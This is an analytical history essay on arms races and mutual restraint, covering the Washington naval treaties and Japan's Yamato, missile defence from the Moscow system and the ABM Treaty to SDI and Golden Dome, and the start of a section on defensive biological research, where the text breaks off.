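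Britain may also have trusted the Americans partly because it had no good alternative. In 1901 Lord Selborne, then First Lord, conceded privately that the Americans could build a larger navy than Britain's whenever they chose to pay for it, and a state has little reason to start a race that it expects to lose. Britain became less calm when the Americans challenged it directly. In 1916 Congress voted for a navy equal to any in the world, and after the war British admirals began to count American ships as well, until the naval treaty of 1922 fixed the numbers for both countries.

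## The Washington naval limits, 1922–1936

The United States, Britain and Japan fought on the same side in the First World War, but within two years of the armistice they were building or planning battle fleets against one another. The American programme dated from 1916. Japan wanted an "eight-eight" fleet of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, strong enough to defeat any American fleet that crossed the Pacific. Britain had cancelled three ships in the hope that the Americans would slow down too. When they did not, the British government reluctantly decided over the winter of 1920–21 to build again. John Maurer of the US Naval War College gives this account in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). He quotes Prime Minister David Lloyd George warning that a race with the United States would bring "precisely the same tension" as the race with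 Germany before 1914.

### Stopping where they stood

US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington on 12 November 1921 by proposing that the naval powers stop building battleships at once and scrap many of those they had. He did not ask what any of the fleets were for. Japan's navy minister, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, said that Japan's geographical position entitled it to slightly more than 60% of the others' tonnage, and perhaps to near equality in vessels of "strictly defensive character". Hughes refused to argue on those terms. In a US State Department telegram to Tokyo, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he explained that he had taken the fleets as they stood, counting unfinished ships for the part already built. By that measure Japan had nearer 50% of American strength than 60%, so he considered 60% generous. He thought that a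 higher ratio based on each country's supposed needs would lead back to competitive building.

Five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. The table lists their limits, taken from the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

| | Battleships and battle cruisers, total tons | Number of ships if all are of the maximum size | Aircraft carriers, total tons |
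|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |

The treaty limited the capital-ship tonnage of the three largest navies, those of the United States, Britain and Japan, in a ratio of 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns of more than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions nobody could start one for ten years. Japan insisted on keeping its newest battleship, the *Mutsu*, so the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones.

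Hughes's proposal meant destroying over half of the three navies' capital-ship tonnage, built or under construction, according to Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922). Outsiders could see much of the destruction. Within six months the owner of a condemned ship had to remove the guns, the turrets and either the side armour or the main engines. Within eighteen months it had to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target.

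The powers also promised to tell one another when they authorised, began and finished each replacement ship, and to report its displacement, length, beam and draught. They did not provide for inspectors. The required details were too few to expose the kind of design secrets that Tirpitz had guarded in 1909. The powers did not have to report a ship's armour, or even the calibre of its guns, although the treaty limited the calibre.

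One clause did depend on purpose, as it let the powers rebuild their old battleships only to protect them against aircraft and submarines, adding no more than 3,000 tons to each. The Americans improved theirs so much that by the early 1930s many American officers thought their fleet was better than Britain's. British officials complained that the work violated the treaty.

### Article XIX and the width of the Pacific

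The Japanese naval staff had insisted on 70% of American strength and regarded 60% as a defeat. According to Sadao Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, the Japanese had obtained a confidential American war plan, and they gathered from such reports that the US fleet needed at least a three-to-two superiority to cross the Pacific, cut off Japan's trade and win. A Japanese fleet of 70% would hold the American advantage to 1.43 to 1, while a fleet of 60% would let it reach 1.67 to 1, which was enough to win. The treaty allowed Japan 315,000 tons and the United States 525,000. The Americans needed 472,500 tons to attack a fleet of that size, so they had a margin of 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships.

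According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, the Japanese also calculated that they needed odds of 7 to 5 in the first battle to be able to win the next one, and that a fleet 60% the size of the American one would give them only 6 to 5. These odds imply that half of the American fleet arrives first. A rule published during the war by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester shows why one ship in ten made such a difference. Fighting power grows with the square of numbers, so if A ships destroy B similar ships, √(A² − B²) of the A ships survive. Seven ships that beat five have about 4.9 left (√24) to meet the other five on nearly equal terms. Six ships that beat five have only about 3.3 left (√11) and would probably lose the second battle.

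The calculation changes if the American ships arrive in poor condition. Weapons and Warfare puts the western Pacific about 3,000 miles from Pearl Harbor and 5,000 from the American west coast. A fleet can lose fighting strength as it moves away from its last well-equipped base, because ships break down, run short of fuel or stay behind to guard supplies. If the loss were 10% (an invented figure) for every 1,000 miles, five ships from Pearl Harbor would arrive with the strength of three and a half.

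| Japan's fleet, if the American fleet is 10 | Nearest American base | Japanese ships left after the first battle | American strength in the second battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Western Pacific | 4.9 | 5 |
| 6 | Western Pacific | 3.3 | 5 |
| 6 | Pearl Harbor | 4.9 | 3.5 |

On these numbers, Japan was safer with 60% of American tonnage and no American base nearby than with 70% and a large American base at Guam or Manila. Even if the whole American fleet crossed the Pacific together, it would have the fighting strength of only 367,500 tons, an advantage of 1.17 to 1. Japan had a smaller fleet and the same ocean to cross, so it could not threaten California either.

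Kato thought these bases mattered more than bargaining over the ratio. In December 1921 he asked Hughes to freeze the fortifications at Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, saying that news of American works on the Pacific islands always alarmed the Japanese public. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a State Department record of 1936, preserves the minutes. Hughes first distinguished between a naval base, which might count as offensive, and fortifications built purely for defence. Article XIX of the treaty dropped this distinction. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to add no bases, fortifications, repair facilities or coast defences on most of their Pacific islands. Coastal guns at Guam would have protected the harbour from which an American fleet could attack. The freeze did not cover Hawaii or Singapore.

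Japan treated the freeze on base fortifications as one of its conditions for accepting the ratio. The American ambassador, Warren, reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* that the foreign minister, Uchida, would accept the 60% ratio as part of a general Pacific agreement that included fortifications.

Battleships looked no more defensive in 1922 than they had in 1909, but Article XIX made attack harder by barring new fortifications at Pacific bases such as Guam. On Jervis's account, that weakens the security dilemma even when offensive and defensive weapons look alike. The article was also partly a costly signal, because a United States that planned to attack Japan would have been reluctant to give up fortifying Guam. But neither Washington nor London wanted to pay for such bases, so they sacrificed less than they seemed to. The distance between Japan and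 its rivals' main bases also protected Japan when it acted close to home. Hong Kong lay exposed, and by 1936 an American general was calling the Philippines indefensible.

### Cruisers, and Japan's exit

The treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on how many a navy could have, and the competition moved to cruisers. Japan and France built cruisers and submarines to make up for their smaller battle fleets. Britain said it needed more cruisers than anyone else to defend a worldwide empire, and the Admiralty aimed at more than twice the American number. In 1921, Hughes had refused to discuss this kind of argument from national needs. British and American negotiators could not settle the cruiser dispute at the 1927 Geneva conference, and the conference failed.

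In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan reached a compromise that extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. In the same treaty, formally the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the signatories agreed not to begin replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936, with an exception for France and Italy. Maurer considers the cruiser race much cheaper and less provocative than the battleship race it replaced. The analyst Bruce Berkowitz compares the limits to price controls, which hold prices down without removing the causes of inflation. The two views are compatible, because the rivalry continued but a rival's lead in cruisers was less frightening than a lead in battleships.

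The treaty had immediately made enemies in Japan. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, wept on the day Japan accepted 60% and shouted that for him the war with America had started. He became vice-chief of the naval staff in 1922. In February 1923 Japan adopted an internal defence policy that named the United States as its main hypothetical enemy and called a clash inevitable "sooner or later". Foreigners could not have detected this policy by counting Japanese battleships, since Japan was carrying out the treaty at the time.

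Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi had to override the naval staff to get the London treaty. Civilian leaders lost ground after the Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931, and *Return to great power competition* describes how the navy argued its case directly to the public from 1933. Japan demanded naval equality, and in December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936, and the limits lapsed at the end of that year.

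### What outsiders knew about the *Yamato*

Japan laid the keel of the battleship *Yamato* on 4 November 1937, ten months after the limits ended, so the ship broke no treaty and Japan had no duty to disclose its dimensions. The builders hid the work behind camouflage netting, but foreign naval attachés still found out roughly how many ships Japan was building. In January 1938 the American attaché reported two battleships of well over 35,000 tons under construction, with a third planned and possibly a fourth. A chronology on the naval reference site NavWeaps shows that foreigners had much more trouble finding out about the ships' size and guns.

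| Date | Who made the estimate | Tons | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | British, German and French attachés | 45,000 | Twelve 16-inch |
| October 1942 | US Office of Naval Intelligence | 35,000 | Nine 16-inch |
| February 1944 | US photo interpreters and ship designers | At least 60,000 | Nine 18-inch |
| August 1944 | US Office of Naval Intelligence | 40,000 | Probably not larger than 16-inch |

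The *Yamato* carried nine 18.1-inch guns. The Japanese had always called them "special type 40 cm", or about 16 inches, and when the Americans intercepted the phrase in 1943, it reinforced their belief that the guns were 16-inch. Weapons and Warfare's *Yamato 1941 Part I* (2020) says the US Navy did not learn the true figures until after the war. The chronology contradicts this, but it also shows that naval intelligence discounted good evidence from aerial photographs for months.

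Errors of this size would have upset the calculations of 1922. If two ships counted at 35,000 tons each actually weigh 60,000, Japan has 50,000 uncounted tons, nearly the whole margin by which the American treaty fleet exceeded a three-to-two advantage over Japan's. The Japanese ships' guns also outranged American 16-inch guns by about 3,000 yards. Japan intended quality to make up for numbers. The navy minister said in secret testimony to the Japanese parliament, which the American attaché reported in 1936, that freedom to design ships for Japan's own needs would bring "an advantage which obviates the necessity for numerical equality". The Americans knew of this intention and had a fair idea of the number of ships, but they badly underestimated what each ship could do.

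### Why the restraint lasted

The treaties held off a new generation of giant battleships for about fifteen years. Battleships were easy to count, which helps explain how the powers managed without inspectors. But Harold and Margaret Sprout, the historians who put most weight on verification, thought the treaty had too little of it. In their 1940 history, which Ernest May summarises in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, they credited the conference with preventing an arms race but urged later negotiators to police performance and rely less on good will. Ease of counting also does not explain why the restraint ended, because Japan's existing battleships were no harder to count in 1934 than in 1922. The 1927 Geneva talks failed over cruisers, even though outsiders could count those too.

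Financial pressure explains more of the agreement. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Kato had told the Japanese parliament in 1919 that Japan was "simply not up to" competing with the United States, so a guaranteed 60% of American capital-ship tonnage was a good bargain for Japan. Berkowitz argues that domestic politics would have prevented heavy spending on battleships anyway and that the treaty may have been irrelevant. The historian Roger Dingman thinks domestic politics was also the main influence on the American proposal.

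Maurer disagrees with Berkowitz, and the record of 1921 supports him. Britain had already decided to build despite the cost, and President Warren Harding privately said that the United States would race the other powers if they refused his terms. British and Japanese leaders expected a treaty that would let them build more ships, and after another year of work, several ships under construction might have been too close to completion to scrap. Money was short again during the Depression, yet Japan demanded a larger navy.

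Maurer gives most weight to political relations. In Washington the powers also signed agreements on China and the Pacific, and Britain gave up the alliance with Japan that had worried the Americans. The naval limits lasted while the governments wanted this wider settlement and collapsed after Japan turned against it. This explanation fits the dates better than the others, although relations were always better between governments than between navies. In 1923 the Japanese naval staff was planning for war, and the limits survived because ministers could still overrule it.

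In 1936 Britain suggested renewing Article XIX on its own. Norman Davis, who had represented the United States in the naval talks, told a meeting in Washington that the article was "merely a link in a chain" and that Japan had broken the chain in several places. As Pell recorded, Davis said the United States had given up its superiority in the Pacific in return for a pledge of political stability but got extreme instability. Those at the meeting agreed to reject Britain's suggestion.

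## Missile defence, from the Moscow system to Golden Dome

Since the 1960s the United States, the Soviet Union, Russia and China have all worried about other countries' missile defences and worked on weapons that could get past them. Yet if rivals accept any build-up as defensive, it should be missile defence, because an interceptor can only destroy another missile in flight, whereas a battleship can bombard a coast as well as guard one.

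They had reason to worry, because interceptors can make it safer for their owner to strike first. Interceptors harm nobody by themselves, apart from a few types that could also hit satellites.

### What a shield does to a rival's arsenal

Nuclear states deter each other by being able to retaliate. American defence secretary Robert McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967) defined "assured destruction" as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a surprise attack. A "first-strike capability" is the ability to destroy enough of the other side's forces that it cannot retaliate. Interceptors can stop some of the warheads that survive a first strike, though they cannot carry out the strike itself.

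Suppose a state thinks that 100 of its warheads must reach their targets for its threat of retaliation to work. If its rival has no shield, it needs 100 warheads to survive the rival's attack. If the rival's shield stops 80% of warheads, only one in five gets through, so it needs 500:

warheads to launch = warheads that must arrive ÷ (1 − share stopped)

At 90% the answer is 1,000, so an improvement of ten percentage points doubles the requirement.

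A surprise attack and a missile shield can together prevent a level of retaliation that neither would prevent alone. McNamara said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. Without a Soviet shield, the United States could have lost 1,800 of these weapons to a surprise attack and still delivered 400. With a shield that stopped 80%, 440 would have arrived if the United States had lost none beforehand, but only 220 if a Soviet attack had destroyed half. To deliver 400 after losing half, the United States would have needed 4,000 weapons on alert.

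A small arsenal is in much more danger than a large one, as these invented figures show.

| | Large arsenal | Small arsenal |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads before the war | 4,000 | 200 |
| Left after a first strike that destroys 90% | 400 | 20 |
| Arrive if a shield stops 80% of those | 80 | 4 |
| Arrive if a shield can stop 20 warheads and no more | 380 | 0 |

Eighty warheads would ruin any country, but a reckless attacker might gamble on surviving four. The last row is closer to a real shield, which has a fixed number of interceptors. Such a shield would barely weaken the larger state's deterrent but would eliminate the smaller state's. A state that expects to lose 90% of its warheads in a first strike must build ten more for one more to survive, so each interceptor that works could lead it to build ten warheads.

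The position of the interceptors matters too. Interceptors around missile silos protect their owner's ability to retaliate, so a rival that doesn't plan to strike first has little to fear from them. Interceptors around cities are more threatening because they protect their owner from retaliation.

Outsiders can count interceptors, but they can't see how well the interceptors would work, and even the owner may not know. McNamara said that planners had to assume the "worst plausible case". Suppose a shield would stop half of all warheads, but a cautious rival with 100 warheads assumes it would stop 90% and builds up to 1,000 so that 100 would still get through. Five hundred would then get through, five times as many as the shield was meant to protect against.

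### Moscow's interceptors and American multiple warheads

By 1967 the Soviet Union was installing interceptors around Moscow, in a system the Americans called Galosh. Some American officials feared that a second network, the Tallinn system, might also stop missiles. Krepon's *Why MIRV?* quotes John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, telling Congress in 1969 that the Soviet Union could convert Tallinn's anti-aircraft interceptors for this purpose.

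The United States was already developing the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which lets one missile release several warheads at separate targets. A missile with three warheads forces the defender to use at least three interceptors, so the attacker can overwhelm a defence without building more missiles. McNamara told *Life* magazine in September 1967 that MIRVs would "exhaust their defenses" and match the size of each weapon more closely to its target.

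American officials and strategists disagreed about the main purpose of MIRVs. Foster described them as a hedge against Soviet defences. So did Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, though he added in a 1985 essay, quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), that they were a cheap way to modernise the missile force when Congress was hostile to other options. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter told the Senate in 1969 that MIRVs were a response to the many scattered Soviet targets, and that the counter to interceptors was a simpler cluster of warheads that were not separately aimed.

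Later events support Wohlstetter. In 1974 James Schlesinger, then defence secretary, told senators that the United States would not deploy MIRVs if the Soviet Union had no missile defences. But the United States had been deploying them since 1970, and it continued after a 1972 treaty limited Soviet interceptors to a token number. According to Gerard Smith, who led the American side in the talks, each government made proposals on MIRVs that it could expect the other to refuse. The Americans proposed banning deployment but keeping the right to produce and stockpile the weapons, which they had already tested. The Soviets proposed banning production, which nobody could check, but allowing the tests they still needed.

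A 1976 weapons-laboratory history, released through the National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*, traces the concept mainly to 1962. By then designers had made thermonuclear warheads small enough for one missile to carry several, and space engineers were learning to put several satellites into different orbits from one vehicle. It also lists the "enhancement of a first-strike capability" among the expected benefits, because more warheads could hit more Soviet missile bases. So the Moscow system gave American officials a good argument for MIRVs and may have sped up their development, but the United States had other reasons to want them. MIRVs were supposed to preserve America's ability to retaliate, but they also gave the Soviet Union a new reason to fear an American attack.

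### Kosygin at Glassboro

In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson and McNamara met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), this was the first time the United States had put the case for limiting missile defences to Soviet leaders. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* records that Johnson repeatedly asked for a time and place for McNamara to meet Soviet experts. Kosygin replied that offensive weapons, not missile defences, were the root of the problem. He was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones, and he accused the Americans of taking a "commercial approach".

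He had been blunter with the British earlier that year. According to a British record in the National Security Archive, he told the foreign secretary that any child knew offensive weapons were easier to buy, and asked what kind of philosophy "concerned itself with killing people in the cheapest possible way". According to another record in the same archive, he admitted that one side's defences stimulated the other to develop new offensive weapons. But he argued that if every country could perfect its defences, nuclear war would be impossible and mankind could live in peace.

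Kosygin's conclusion follows if the defences are perfect and everybody gets them at the same time. Until then, one side's defences may be better than the other's, and imperfect defences work best against the few missiles that survive a surprise attack. He may also have suspected that the Americans wanted to ban the one kind of weapon in which they were behind. In a letter to Secretary of State Dean Rusk that August, held by the National Security Archive, an American diplomat in Moscow said he was puzzled by Soviet suspicions, since "we were not trying to freeze an advantage". But the United States did have a large lead in long-range missiles, and a limit on defences alone would have protected that lead. That may be why Kosygin kept asking for talks on both offensive and defensive weapons, even after Johnson and McNamara assured him that they wanted the same.

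In San Francisco on 18 September 1967, McNamara said that whatever the United States and the Soviet Union intended, a build-up by either, or even a realistic possibility of one, would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2014). He applied this "action-reaction phenomenon" to defensive weapons as well as offensive ones. If the United States put a heavy shield over the whole country, he said, the Soviet Union would add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out.

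McNamara then announced that the United States would build a shield anyway, but against China. He said the decision did not make an agreement with the Soviet Union any less urgent (U.S. Department of Defense, 1967). China had tested its first nuclear weapon only three years before and had no missile that could reach the United States. By McNamara's theory, China should have responded more strongly than the Soviet Union, because it had the smaller arsenal.

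### The 1972 treaty

By 1972 both superpowers had accepted most of McNamara's argument. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned any defence of a whole country and allowed each side two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow. The United States chose to defend a missile field in North Dakota, and that site operated from October 1975 until February 1976, when Congress decided to stop paying for it.

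A hundred interceptors could stop at most 100 warheads, less than 5% of what the United States had on alert in 1967. The treaty also restricted radars and barred interceptors based in space, at sea or on mobile launchers. If it had limited only interceptors, a state could have prepared the parts of a national shield that took longest to build and added the interceptors later. The British had a similar worry in 1909, when they thought Krupp might be stockpiling gun mountings. Each side could check the other's large radars and fixed launchers with its own satellites, so neither had to admit inspectors.

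Soviet strategic warheads rose from roughly 2,000 in 1972 to about 12,000 in 1990, although on the action–reaction theory the Soviet Union should have had less reason to add offensive weapons once the United States gave up its missile shield. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, make this build-up central to the case for missile defence. They argue that the United States gave up its shield expecting Soviet restraint, and got a faster build-up instead. They quote Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, as saying "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". They accept that the superpowers influenced each other but argue that American programmes were not the main cause of Soviet ones, which would mean that a state gains nothing by leaving itself undefended.

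The Soviet figures show that limiting defences was not enough to end the race. They are weaker evidence that the Soviet Union would have built as much whatever the United States did, because the United States had given up interceptors but kept adding warheads. It deployed MIRVs on land-based missiles in 1970 and on submarines in 1971, so a Soviet planner in 1975 would have seen an American build-up and little restraint. The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs on land-based missiles in 1975 and on submarines in 1978, and much of the growth in its warheads came from putting several on each missile.

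Trachtenberg and colleagues also cite a 1973 CIA analysis that concluded Moscow probably signed the treaty to limit competition where the United States had a technical lead. That motive would be selfish, but Moscow would have had no need to limit American defences if it had expected them to be harmless.

### Star Wars and the Soviet response

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme for a shield that would destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. The government named it the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed Star Wars. The Soviet government immediately accused the United States of trying to escape retaliation for a first strike, although at the 1967 Glassboro summit the Soviet premier had defended missile defences against American objections.

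American intelligence understood the Soviet complaint, because it had applied the same reasoning to the interceptors around Moscow. In an estimate dated March 1984, it judged that the Soviets probably would not trust their defences against a full American attack, but would see considerable value in them against a "degraded U.S. retaliatory attack", meaning one made with the missiles left after a Soviet strike.

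Reagan offered to share missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union, to prove that neither side needed its missiles any longer. If both sides had defences, the United States would lose much of the advantage that worried Moscow. But the technology did not exist yet, and a later president would have had to deliver it, so Reagan gave up nothing by making the offer. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take it seriously when the United States would not even share equipment for dairies. Sharing would also have been dangerous for the Americans, because Soviet engineers who knew how the defences worked would have had a better chance of defeating them.

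How the Soviet Union responded remained uncertain for decades. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. At first the leadership did little beyond diplomacy. A Soviet commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry still saw an opportunity, and in July 1985 it won approval for two huge packages of research on missile defences and space weapons. The research was meant to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed its own missile defence, but the government did not commit to deploying anything.

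Most of the projects in these packages were older than SDI. In 1987 the government approved two further programmes, which aimed to defeat the American shield instead of copying it. Engineers studied faster-burning rockets, which would leave less time for an attack during launch, and missiles that rotated so that a laser could not keep heating one spot. They also designed a version of the heavy SS-18 missile with eight second stages, each of which would become a separate target while the rocket was still climbing.

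| Soviet project | When it began | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors for a new Moscow system | Approved in 1978 | Deployed between 1990 and 1992 |
| *Skif*, a laser weapon in orbit | 1976 | A mock-up failed to reach orbit in May 1987; work stopped that year |
| *Kontakt*, an anti-satellite rocket for fighter aircraft | November 1984, after American tests of a similar weapon | Never reached flight tests |
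| *IS-MU*, a ground-launched anti-satellite weapon | By 1984 | Entered service in 1991, withdrawn in 1993 |
| *Naryad-V*, a more capable anti-satellite weapon | Approved in 1985 | One suborbital test in 1990 |
| *Albatros*, a warhead that glides through the atmosphere | 1987 | Flew twice in 1990 |
| Missiles with many second stages | Studied under the 1987 programme | Never built |

The table partly supports the defenders' claim that the Soviets would have built anyway, since the most expensive projects would have existed without Reagan. But the designers of *Albatros* offered it as a way to defeat an American shield, and SDI gave Soviet weapons designers an argument for more money even though Soviet scientists doubted that SDI would work. A shield can therefore strengthen the people in a rival state who want to build, even if no one there believes in the technology.

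These people lost influence after 1986. Gorbachev wanted an arms agreement, and in February 1987 officials cancelled the experiments on *Skif* that might have looked like weapons tests. Confidence in cheap countermeasures also made an agreement easier, because the Soviet Union could reduce its missiles without first stopping SDI. Podvig therefore thinks SDI delayed the agreements of the late 1980s, while Trachtenberg and colleagues think it showed the Soviet leadership that it could not compete and helped to bring down the Soviet system. Podvig has the better evidence. In the internal documents, the cost of military programmes became a prominent issue only around 1988, after the main decisions on SDI. He also finds that very few of the Soviet projects were new, so they can't have added much to the economic strain.

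His documents also contradict the claim by Trachtenberg and colleagues that Soviet offensive and defensive programmes accelerated after the United States scaled back SDI. Soviet work on missile defences slowed from 1987, and research on beam weapons seems to have ended.

Podvig cannot show how far the Soviet Union would have gone against a real shield, since SDI never produced one. Moscow kept most of its countermeasures as contingency plans, to be used if arms talks failed or the United States withdrew from the 1972 treaty.

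### The withdrawal of 2002

President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The United States wanted to defend itself against a small number of missiles from North Korea and perhaps Iran, and it said the new system was not meant to stop a Russian attack. Critics predicted an arms race, but in the same year Bush and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, signed the Moscow Treaty, which Trachtenberg and colleagues connect with the largest reduction in deployed nuclear weapons in history.

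This is the defenders' best case. McNamara had said that a build-up would "necessarily" cause a reaction, but Russia cut its forces while the Americans prepared to install interceptors. This was partly because there were so few interceptors. The United States had 44 by 2017, and even if every one hit a warhead, Russia had well over a thousand more. Russia was also short of money and had ageing missiles to retire. But it did react in a way that doesn't show in its warhead total. The day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. A country that expected to face a shield would most want to keep those warheads.

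In March 2018 Putin presented a set of new weapons and said they were Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. They included a heavy missile, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-powered torpedo and the Avangard, a warhead that glides and manoeuvres at high speed. The weapons fit his explanation, because the torpedo and the cruise missile avoid interceptors designed for ballistic missiles, and a gliding warhead is hard to hit because its path is hard to predict.

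The Avangard appears to descend from *Albatros*, a glide vehicle that Soviet designers began fifteen years before the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, so the withdrawal clearly didn't cause its invention. But the Soviet Union had conceived *Albatros* as a response to an earlier American missile shield, and its plans for a possible American withdrawal included gliding warheads. Podvig reports that Russia tested the old vehicle again in February 2004 as a response to American missile-defence plans, and it seems to have been acting on such a plan. Russia would probably have modernised its missiles anyway, but it is harder to see why it would have wanted these particular ones if it had never expected to face a shield.

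### China's growing arsenal

China should be the easier case, because its arsenal resembles the small one in the arithmetic. In the early 2000s it had about twenty missiles that could reach the American mainland. The Pentagon estimates that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024, and expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. In 2021 researchers found about 300 new missile silos in satellite images.

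A simple calculation about interceptors can produce growth of this size. Suppose China wants twenty warheads to reach the United States and expects a first strike to destroy 90% of its arsenal. Without American missile defences, it needs 200 warheads. If 44 interceptors each stop one warhead, 64 must survive the first strike, so China needs 640. These totals are close to the Pentagon's estimates, but the match depends on the assumptions. If the United States fired four interceptors at each warhead, it could stop only eleven, and China would need 310.

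Missile defence is less able to explain the timing of China's build-up. The United States first announced a shield against China in 1967 and began installing its present interceptors in 2004, yet China's fastest nuclear growth started around 2020. Trachtenberg and colleagues cite an assessment from 2000 that China's modernisation programmes had begun over a decade earlier and were "probably not a direct response" to American defence plans. That assessment predates the new silos by twenty years, so it cannot show whether missile defence prompted China to build them. Sceptics of the missile-defence explanation also point to the risk of a war over Taiwan, in which a larger arsenal might discourage American intervention, and to Xi Jinping's wish for a military equal to America's.

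A long delay doesn't rule out a reaction, since China was poorer in 2004 and may have waited to see whether the American system would grow. The type of weapon is better evidence than the number of silos, because silos would be useful for any of these purposes. In 2021 China tested a glide vehicle that travelled part way around the world in orbit. Such a weapon could approach the United States from the south, avoiding defences built mainly to face missiles coming over the Arctic. China would have much less reason to develop it if it weren't worried about American defences. These defences probably explain some of what China is building, but nobody has shown how much.

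### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a shield, later named Golden Dome, to protect the United States against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. For more than twenty years, American governments had told both countries that US missile defences were not aimed at them. In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China called the project "deeply destabilizing" and warned that it would turn space into an arena of armed confrontation.

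The full shield would need interceptors in orbit to hit missiles while their engines were still burning, and no country has deployed such a system. The engines burn for only a few minutes, and a satellite in low orbit spends most of its time over other parts of the world, so very few interceptors would be close enough to help. Wilkins (2026), in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, cites an American Physical Society report that stopping one modern solid-fuel missile could take at least 1,600 interceptors. He multiplies this by the roughly 750 long-range missiles that Russia and China may have to get 1.2 million interceptors. That is probably too high, because missiles launched thousands of miles apart would meet different interceptors from the same constellation. But a rival could launch many missiles together from one region, and each would require its own large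 group of interceptors.

The cost estimates differ so widely partly because they describe different shields.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme | Golden Dome through 2035 | $185 billion |
| Congressional Budget Office | Space-based interceptors alone | More than $700 billion |
| Congressional Budget Office | A shield that fully meets Trump's order, over 20 years | $1.2 trillion |
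| American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank | Golden Dome over 20 years | $3.6 trillion |
| American Enterprise Institute | Up to 85,400 space interceptors, with a success rate near 100% | Up to $6 trillion |

Golden Dome's first stage is much smaller than the system Trump ordered. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, Guetlein plans to connect and upgrade existing systems by 2028 to deter a limited attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike, which would kill American leaders before they could order a response. Directed-energy weapons and other technology that isn't ready yet would follow by 2035. A shield against decapitation protects the ability to retaliate, as interceptors around a missile silo do. If Trump had ordered only that, Russia and China might have found it fairly easy to accept.

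By the end of 2026 it was doubtful whether Golden Dome would get much more money. Congress had provided about $22.9 billion by April, roughly 2% of the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the full shield. The Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations* reports that Senate appropriators then cut a request for $17.5 billion to $9.4 billion. Democrats, who had questioned the project's cost and need, won control of Congress in November's elections and were due to take over in January. *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, cites Bloomberg reporting that Guetlein said he would not go ahead with space interceptors unless the price was acceptable. The Pentagon had signed prototype contracts with twelve companies in April and had since dropped several of them from parts of the competition.

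The American defence budget is public, as the German navy laws were, so Russia and China can see how little of the shield the United States has paid for. But McNamara warned that rivals also react to build-ups that are only realistic possibilities. A missile that Russia or China orders now may still be in service in the 2040s, and a later Congress could fund the rest of the shield. Both countries can also start building more warheads immediately without breaking any agreement with the United States. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and China never belonged to it.

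## Research on biological weapons for the sake of defence

Defences against biological weapons are harder for a rival to judge than missile interceptors. A laboratory may need a new strain to test whether a vaccine works against it, and may have to build something close to an enemy's weapon to learn how much harm it would do. The defender then has a small amount of the strain or weapon it fears, along with knowledge that would also help an attacker. AI companies similarly justify building dangerous models by saying they need to study them.

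### A ban that depends on purpose

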